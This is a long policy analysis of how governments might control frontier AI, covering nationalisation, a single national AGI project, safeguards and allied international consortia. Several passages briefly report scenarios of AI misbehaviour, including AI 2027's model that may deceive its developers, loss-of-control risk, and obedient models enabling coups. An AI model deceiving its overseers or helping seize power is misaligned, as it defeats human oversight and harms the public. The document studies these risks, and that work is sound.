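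Lawsuits can leave a company's legal position uncertain for longer than its lead lasts. Anthropic waited 171 days for the California court's final ruling and 200 days for the appeals court's. At the current doubling rate, the time horizons of frontier models grow about 3.5-fold in 200 days. The delay can help either side. In the appeals case it helped the government, because the court refused to suspend the designation while deciding whether it was legal.

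The government may also lack the skill to run an AI company. Michael's memo warned of hidden backdoors in Claude, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it or see what the military asks the model. Officials who misunderstood this would struggle to manage the training of a new model. In 1952, Truman appointed the steel companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government. An AI company's managers might likewise run it for the government, but officials would then depend on the people they had just overruled.

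A government that seized Anthropic in August 2026 would still have needed most of its researchers, because by Anthropic's own measure Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research. That may change. If AI systems did the research, a state could take the weights and the data centres and have the models build their successors, so it would need far fewer researchers.

Dependence on staff also protects the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation to seize or abuse power, and that AI could remove this need. An engineer can refuse to help build a mass surveillance system, but a model trained to obey will not refuse. The automation that would make a state takeover practical would therefore also make misuse of that takeover harder to stop. Refusals by staff still have some force. According to the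 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

### Simulation games and AI 2027

No government has taken over a frontier AI company, so researchers have used games to explore what might happen. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies during several years of AI development, and facilitators decide the results of their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held over four years. It reports that races between players were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that players struggled to align companies' interests with those of their governments.

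The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which drew on about 25 such exercises. In it, China brings its leading AI researchers together in a state-directed project in 2026. The United States moves more slowly. After Chinese spies steal a model from the leading American company, some officials want to nationalise the company, but the president fears that this would halt its progress and instead adds security requirements to its defence contract. Later a leak reveals that the company's newest model may be deceiving its developers, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up when employees protest.

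Only some of this now looks plausible. The US government did turn first to contracts, but the scenario's company was far more cooperative than Anthropic. China has not merged its developers, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still competing in late 2026.

Games are useful for finding moves that planners have overlooked and for showing officials how little time they might have. They can't show how likely any outcome is, because the designers choose how fast AI improves and which actions succeed. Players who volunteer for a game about AI risk also may not behave like a real president, and they can nationalise a company in one turn, without paying its shareholders or waiting 200 days for a judge. If players in many games make the same choice, that may only mean that the rules reward it.

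### Arguments for and against public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if investors abandon them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that frontier models lose their value within months and may never earn enough to repay investors, although the public benefits from them. Under their proposal, Congress would oversee the research, and regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Public laboratories could also avoid duplicating expensive training runs.

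This plan would cost much less than seizing a successful company, because the government would buy when prices were low. But Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let those who object go elsewhere. That is a poor way to preserve a lead while private companies are still hiring, though it might be acceptable for a public service. They point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which show that a state can build useful models, but none is at the frontier.

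Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and government stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition. A government with shares in some companies would have to decide which ones deserved support, and would be tempted to protect them from newcomers. He also fears that state control of systems people use to find information would threaten free speech. He would deal with the risks of AI through general taxes and regulations.

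Thierer's argument about competition is strongest while nobody knows the best way to build advanced AI. It is less convincing in a takeoff, where one company might get so far ahead that competition ends without government intervention. His worry about political control applies however fast AI advances, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives it some support.

Trump's adviser David Sacks rejected a federal rescue of AI companies in November 2025. He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. Schneier and Sanders describe the best models as nearly interchangeable. If all three are right, nationalising one company would give the state little control over the American lead, because its rivals would soon have equally good models. To control the lead, the government would have to control Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the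 same time.

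## Deciding whether to run a single national AGI project

A national AGI project is a state-led programme that concentrates a country's frontier AI development. In the fullest version, the US government would merge the AI laboratories of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and give the new organisation most of the country's AI chips. Officials could then decide how to use the whole American lead over China, instead of one company's share of it. But if the project failed, no other American developer would be close enough to replace it, whereas if the leading company failed today, its American rivals would still be ahead of China.

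### What the main proposals would centralise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a single national AGI project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He also expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the researchers might not become government employees.

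Aschenbrenner doubts that start-ups can protect superintelligence from Chinese spies. He also doesn't want a chief executive to command what he thinks will be the most powerful weapon. He has more trust in the courts, laws and military norms that have restrained American governments for centuries. He also fears that competition would push companies through an intelligence explosion too fast, when it might be right to delay a training run by three months.

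The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission, which advises Congress, wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, for AI supplies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such a programme could pay several competing companies, so it might not centralise research.

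Harris and Harris (2025) give the most detailed plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which they wrote for the consultancy Gladstone AI after interviewing more than 100 specialists. The Energy Department would supervise a partnership, but the laboratories would still build the AI because most of the specialists, including some officials, doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day. Officials would monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Investors would receive profits from any models safe to sell.

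| Proposal | What it would bring together | Who would do the research | The government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Researchers, chips and money | One merged team | Command |
| The Commission | Money and priority for supplies | Contractors, possibly several | Customer |
| Harris and Harris | Frontier research at a new, secure data centre | The laboratories' own staff | Supervision and security |

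Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories, and they think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all of them. But if Chinese developers regularly obtained the best American weights, their own models should trail by less than the measured four to eight months. China might be keeping stolen models secret, or it might lack the chips to run them widely, but the evidence for regular theft comes mostly from anonymous interviews.

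### Aschenbrenner's forecast and events so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. He thought frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems, would help persuade officials.

Some of this has happened. OpenAI's models have hacked outside systems, and the government has restricted Anthropic's models and excluded the company from defence work. Lichtenberg reports that Trump has also said giving the public a stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". But as of December 2026, the leading companies still have separate staff, chips and investors, and even the White House Accord requires each to form its own safety team.

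Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as a project. If defence contracts and closer supervision are enough, it has nearly come true already, but then it would not imply much centralisation. If it requires a merger, the government would have to change course sharply within about two years, which could happen. Aschenbrenner points out that in 2020 Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The Manhattan Project also began slowly, and the full-scale effort started more than two years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

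### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that officials compare in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo (McKenzie, 2025). Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Trump created it with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), that told the Energy Department to build a platform combining supercomputers, cloud computing, government data and robotic laboratories. Scientists will use the platform to train models for particular fields and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had to choose at least 20 problems to work on, in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

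The Genesis Mission's first year produced 297 research projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Several agencies are contributing to the mission (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*), and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

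The Genesis Mission aims to use AI in science, not to build AGI, so it isn't a national AGI project. Trump's order doesn't merge any companies or give officials authority over their research. The budget is also far too small, since a single data centre for frontier AI can cost many times $5 billion. But the order requires rules for sharing models with companies and procedures for vetting outside researchers, which a national project would also need. It gives this work to the Energy Department, the agency that Harris and Harris would put in charge of a national project.

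Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One important difference is that a national AGI project would mostly reorganise work that companies are already doing. The Manhattan Project added work that nobody would otherwise have done, because no company was trying to build an atomic bomb before it began.

### Whether China has an equivalent

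There is no public evidence that China has merged its AI developers, but Harris and Harris saw signs of a national effort in early 2025. They pointed to a plan to put 1 trillion yuan into AI, which they valued at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, and to the state's treatment of DeepSeek. In addition to the travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff, local governments reportedly told headhunters to stop approaching them, and investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee before making an offer.

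The financing is weak evidence because the state-owned Bank of China plans to spread it across the AI industry over five years. The restrictions show that officials consider DeepSeek important, but not that they direct its research.

A secret project is possible, but everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States couldn't hide a superintelligence data centre, because it would use so much energy. China would presumably have the same difficulty, though it could more easily hide an agreement between companies to share research while using their existing data centres.

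### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having a single Western project with having several. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. They expect this benefit to be modest, because teams inside the project might still race each other and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition can also make companies safer, because they look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want safe products.

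A single American project could either intensify or ease the race with China. If pooling chips lengthened the American lead, the project would have time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research is most valuable. But China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative than separate companies. Politicians who had created it to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause, even with a long lead.

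A single project should be harder to steal from than several. Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so a single project would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that. But Hadshar and Davidson expect China to try harder, and sooner, to steal from a single national project. They therefore think centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than China. They also think the government could protect several companies if it wanted to.

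Their greatest concern is that a single project would concentrate power and make a coup easier. Competing laboratories have the expertise to notice each other's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also sell their advanced models because customers could otherwise go to a rival. A single project could keep its best AI for itself, and it would probably work more closely with the president than several companies could.

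Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising AGI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They think the choice matters less than how well the government designs whichever arrangement it picks.

### Objections to their conclusion

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher should worry more about how many projects could cause a catastrophe. If four projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is 19%. This is the strongest objection to having several projects, since Hadshar and Davidson admit they haven't modelled how this risk compares with the danger of concentrated power. The objection fails if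 a single national project would race so hard that its own risk rose above 19%.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies extinction risk from AI, doubts that several projects would spread power much more evenly than one. They expect massive economic inequality even with several AI developers, and note that people who want power could still use methods such as extortion. Aschenbrenner goes further and warns that the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. But several companies with similarly capable AI could at least resist one another, while nobody would be able to resist a single project in the same way.

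Hadshar and Davidson also assumed that the US government would be able and willing to provide or require strong security at several companies. Two years later, the government relies largely on voluntary agreements, so this part of their case looks weaker than it did in 2024. But a government that can't organise security for three companies might not be able to secure one very large project either.

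### How much time pooling chips would save

Suppose the largest laboratory has 30% of the computing power of all the laboratories in a merger. Pooling their chips would give it 3.3 times as much. To find how long the laboratory would need to grow that much by itself, the formula for converting a compute ratio into time gives

*t* = ln 3.3 / ln *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth in frontier computing power. If *g* is 4, pooling saves 0.86 years, or about ten months.

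| Yearly growth | Time saved by pooling |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 months |
| 3.3-fold | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months |
| 5-fold | 9 months |

Pooling chips saves more time when computing power is growing slowly, because a laboratory would otherwise wait longer to get the same number of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that the computing power used for training could grow fivefold a year for another year or two before slowing. After that, a merger would save more months.

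These figures ignore progress in research methods. If better methods also triple each chip's productivity every year, effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, and pooling saves only about six months. The merged laboratory would also get every company's best methods, but this would add little while the companies are only a month or two apart.

The time saved is a one-off gain, and the merger itself would use some of it up. Staff would have to move, pass security checks and learn each other's software, and some would resign. The country would also test fewer independent approaches, so one wrong decision could delay its entire effort. If progress stops for *r* months during the reorganisation and then continues at a fraction *v* of its former pace, the net gain after another *m* months is

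*G* − *r* − (1 − *v*)*m*

where *G* is the time saved by pooling. The next table uses a *G* of ten months and invented losses.

| Merger | Reorganisation (*r*) | Pace afterwards (*v*) | Net gain after a further year | Time until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 months | 95% | 7.4 months | 13 years |
| Moderately disruptive | 4 months | 85% | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| Badly run | 8 months | 70% | −1.6 months | 7 months |

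If pooling saves only six months, the moderately disruptive merger gains almost nothing after a year. The disruption also comes before the benefits, so an eight-month standstill would erase an American lead of eight months, the highest measured estimate for 2026, before the pooled chips had produced anything. A merger in the middle of a fast takeoff would therefore be especially risky, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that any such project should start early.

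In practice, a project couldn't put every chip into one training run, because the companies' chips are of several types and in many different places. Harris and Harris add that intelligence specialists considered the links between distant sites too vulnerable to spies, and that early research suggests nobody can retrofit an existing data centre to the necessary standard. The project could start immediately with the chips it had or wait years for a secure site, but it couldn't have both speed and security at the start.

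### What a national project could afford

A government could also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* bases its estimates on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, whose annual spending peaked at about 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP. Those shares of GDP would be roughly $122 billion and $244 billion today. Epoch AI estimates that $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly two years ahead of schedule. It describes this as about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's training run, though its own figures give a ratio closer to 6,000.

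Chip prices give a rough check on the estimate. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, so $732 billion buys 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. Running at full speed for 100 days, those chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. Real training runs use chips well below full speed, but newer chips do more per dollar, so the two errors partly cancel.

The project would be two years ahead only if private investment continued. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than a year of Apollo-scale funding. If a government takeover scared those investors away, public money might only replace the lost investment. Harris and Harris therefore want investors to keep earning a return, while the government pays for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

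### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether to centralise. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could go through a system like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

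Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, and either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Other teams would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, follow foreign AI development and work on ways to verify an international agreement. The board would also limit what AI systems doing research could do without human approval.

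Harris and Harris want overseers to speak directly to researchers, because they were repeatedly told that AI companies filter what officials hear. They also suggest that nobody should be alone when using a highly persuasive AI. Hadshar and Davidson would limit the project to training models and testing their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The public would still benefit from competition, though not in frontier research.

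These safeguards might fail just when the project became powerful enough to need them. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt forced it to take him back. A board created by Congress would have more authority, but a president who wanted faster progress could still put its members under heavy pressure. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a government can change its own rules more easily than a company can get rid of its rivals.

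### Using a national project to halt development

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a national project that races to superintelligence reckless and dangerous, and rates its risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high. But it also describes how the project's leaders could use it to support a worldwide halt. If only a few projects were developing frontier AI, only those few would have to stop. The government could also use the project's security measures and its knowledge of foreign AI development to help enforce the halt.

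To stop the project, its leaders would first have to recognise that their plan was too dangerous. One warning sign might be that they couldn't make models resist jailbreaks, since more complicated safety properties would probably be harder still. They would then have to give up the power the project had brought them and persuade other countries to stop too. Harris and Harris also want the option of not building superintelligence, but they think the technology to verify an agreement with China is years away.

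These are good reasons to plan for a halt within any existing project, but weak reasons to start a new project. Congress could instead pass a law that lets the government stop several companies at once, without first creating an organisation whose purpose is to win a race.

### Why a single project is not inevitable

Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable and thinks only its timing and quality are in doubt. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of frontier developers, but not necessarily to one. If developing AGI costs $500 billion and the market for it is worth $1.2 trillion, two companies could each develop it, take half the market and make a profit of $100 billion. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

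A company that automated its research first might still leave the others far behind. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, those models would be about 11 months old. The rule would hardly matter today, because the leading companies are only a month or two apart. In a takeoff, effective computing power would grow faster, so rivals would be fewer months behind. But the difference in capability could be just as large, and the government might then need a stricter limit.

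Governments can also be heavily involved in AI without centralising it. Private contractors build most American weapons, and in 2026 the government intervened repeatedly in AI companies without merging them. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories could finally bring about the project. But that would be a reason to improve security at every laboratory, which the government could do while leaving them as competitors.

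## Sharing frontier development among allied countries

Whether or not the United States merges its AI companies, it could share their work with its allies. None of these allies has a frontier developer of its own, but they could bring money, researchers and parts of the chip supply chain, and might get a say in what American companies build.

Governments can share AI to three degrees:

| Degree of sharing | What allies get | Closest example in 2026 | Who can end it |
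|---|---|---|---|
| Common export rules | Confidence that no member will supply a rival | American, Dutch and Japanese limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | Any supplier country |
| Guaranteed access | Chips and models on agreed terms | None that binds the United States | The supplier's government, unless a treaty stops it |
| Joint development with shared control | Votes, part-ownership and the means to continue alone | None at the frontier | Ideally, no single member |

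Allies often have access to frontier AI technology without a guarantee that it will continue. For example, the 2025 diffusion rule favoured close allies, but the United States wrote it alone and dropped it within months.

### Pax Silica and the Paris Call

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, reports that seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

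Pax Silica comes closest to common export rules. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each still writes its own. On access, they say only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada.

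On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Dutch participation would matter most for chips, because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is Dutch.

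The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is about safety and hardly counts as shared frontier development, because nobody promised to share chips, models or control. Its signatories agreed to develop common methods for testing frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

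Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The governments include Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives an earlier list of six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so allied governments might learn about a dangerous model from its developer even if the US government told them nothing.

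### How allies responded to losing access in June

These ties did not exempt allies from the US order of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, including citizens of the six countries that had founded Pax Silica with the United States six months earlier. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) points out that allies' intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington made no difference.

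Anthropic had given Canada access to Mythos earlier that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canadians took the order as a sign that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Europeans used the same phrase (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026).

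The News International also reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European AI companies. The report came a week after the order, and agencies rarely change suppliers that fast, so this work had probably started before the order. In December, eight European groups agreed to collaborate to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

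### What middle powers could build themselves

A shortage of chips alone would not stop middle powers from training a large model. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If that share applied to the world's 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, these countries had about 3.6 million. American cloud companies own much of that computing power, and Chinese companies rent some of it.

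Suppose a coalition of middle powers could gather a third of the total, or 1.2 million H100 equivalents. That is about 70% of what OpenAI had. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs might use 40% of that. The coalition could then complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in

10²⁷ / (1.2 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

or 24 days.

The coalition would still probably start at least a year behind the United States. Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including rented ones, so if computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the coalition would be more than eight months behind China on that measure. China's models are four to eight months behind American ones, and its developers have more experience with frontier training than anyone in Europe, Canada or Japan.

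Instead of training its own model, the coalition could download the best Chinese open-weight model for free, which is only about four months behind the frontier. The coalition's own model would be worse, but it would have engineers who knew how to train the next one, and it wouldn't depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

The threat of a rival project might also strengthen the allies' position in negotiations with Washington. Forethought, the research group that published Hadshar and Davidson's work on a single Western project, calls this threat an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and Britain built up Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners, and it now has most of the market. But Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and an AI project that took 33 years to catch up would be useless in a takeoff.

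### A CERN for AI and the Multinational AGI Consortium

Allies would gain more from joint development than they could build alone. One model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN shows that governments can share equipment too expensive for most of them to buy separately.

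CERN's rules on publication and voting would cause trouble in a frontier AI project. Its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results, but a laboratory that published its training methods would give them to every rival. With one vote per country, the United States would have no more say than the smallest member, despite supplying most of the chips. The model suits AI safety research better, because members usually want others to use those results.

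In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban anyone else from developing it. The consortium would be highly secure and focused on safety, and members would share the benefits fairly. Companies could still build AI systems for particular tasks.

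If MAGIC's monopoly held, it would remove the pressure to race. But the proposal deliberately leaves out how to persuade countries to accept a moratorium and how to enforce it. If China stayed outside, MAGIC would be one bloc's project with China as a rival, and the moratorium would slow only MAGIC's members.

### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design, based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States run the project day to day but give other countries real influence over a few important decisions.

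Nine countries would found the project. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in making chips. Other countries and companies worth over $1 trillion could buy shares and become members. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

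The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models. Under the draft treaty, members could train other models with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the models couldn't automate much AI research.

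The United States would get 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares held, except that companies' shares would carry none.

Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

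Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, each country would get $263 million plus $6.25 per inhabitant. A country of 10 million would receive about $33 a person and India less than $7. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 a person.

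The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

### Who could block whom

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so with 52% of the votes the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, including choosing the contractor, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

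Suppose the United States wants to deploy a model and all shares carry votes. It has 52% of the vote and needs 66.7%, so it must find another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points in total, so the measure passes by a fraction of a point if they all agree. With equal shares of about 1.9 points each, any one of them could defeat it by withholding support. But the United States could also get the votes it needs from the 33 points held outside the founding group, and then win even if every other founder were opposed.

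Its position is even stronger if some of the shares carry no votes and the two-thirds rule counts only those that do:

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Further support needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |
| 77%, if companies have bought the 23% or nobody has yet | 67.5% | None |
| 67%, if the 10% for countries in good standing also has no votes | 77.6% | None |

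Forethought's main proposal therefore also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would need the support of five allies, and any four allies could block it. The draft treaty leaves this requirement out. Without it, the allies might have no veto when the project begins, because nobody would yet have bought the 23%.

Even with the condition, the allies couldn't force the United States to do anything, because they have at most 48% of the votes without it. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations. The treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run or using a model internally to speed up research. Unless members cover both in the safety policy that the treaty requires, the United States could begin an intelligence explosion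 by simple majority.

### Dividing the weights and the chips

The plan has physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. The project would encrypt the model weights so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of six founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. In a simple version for three holders, the key is 7 and the holders each get one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require six of nine holders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

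This controls who can unlock the weights the first time. But a data centre normally needs the unlocked weights to run a model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Once a model was running there, the US government could seize the data centre and copy the weights.

The plan would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If one leader could use them alone, New Zealand could stop a project in which it had about 2% of the votes. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. American chips would then keep running after a dispute, though the allies would keep theirs too.

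### The Quebec Agreement and the 1946 cut-off

A junior partner can lose access to its ally's work, as Britain did during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the United States to take the idea seriously. Britain was slow to accept an American offer of a joint project. By 1943 the American effort was far larger than Britain's, and its managers had begun to withhold information from the British.

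Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against a third country, or share information about it with one, without the other's consent. The agreement also set up a joint committee in Washington to oversee the work. About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

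In August 1946 the McMahon Act banned the sharing of nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. Britain then built its own bomb, helped by what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos, and tested it in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested its first thermonuclear device.

Britain's one strong remaining bargaining tool was its claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up much of that uranium and its right to be consulted about using the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

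A public treaty would keep Congress from being as uninformed as it was in 1946, but it might not prevent another cut-off. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the order of June 2026 didn't need a new act. Allies would therefore have to rely mainly on things the United States couldn't take back, such as chips on their own soil and staff who know how to train models.

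Allied countries also control supplies that the United States needs. Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory are harder to replace than Congolese uranium was. But stopping the sale of new lithography machines would take years to reduce the number of American chips, and even a memory embargo would leave existing data centres running. These threats would therefore be weak in a six-month takeoff, though strong in one lasting five years.

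### The case for a coalition

The main argument for a coalition is that one government would find it harder to use superintelligence to seize power. Forethought expects members to demand checks because each would fear domination by the others. *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought note, considers an intelligence explosion so large that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. In that case, it would matter a great deal whether one president or several elected governments controlled the project.

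A coalition would also have a better claim to legitimacy than the United States alone, though not a very strong one. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people, and Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to the rest. Sharing profits might still give other countries less reason to steal the weights or race to build their own AI.

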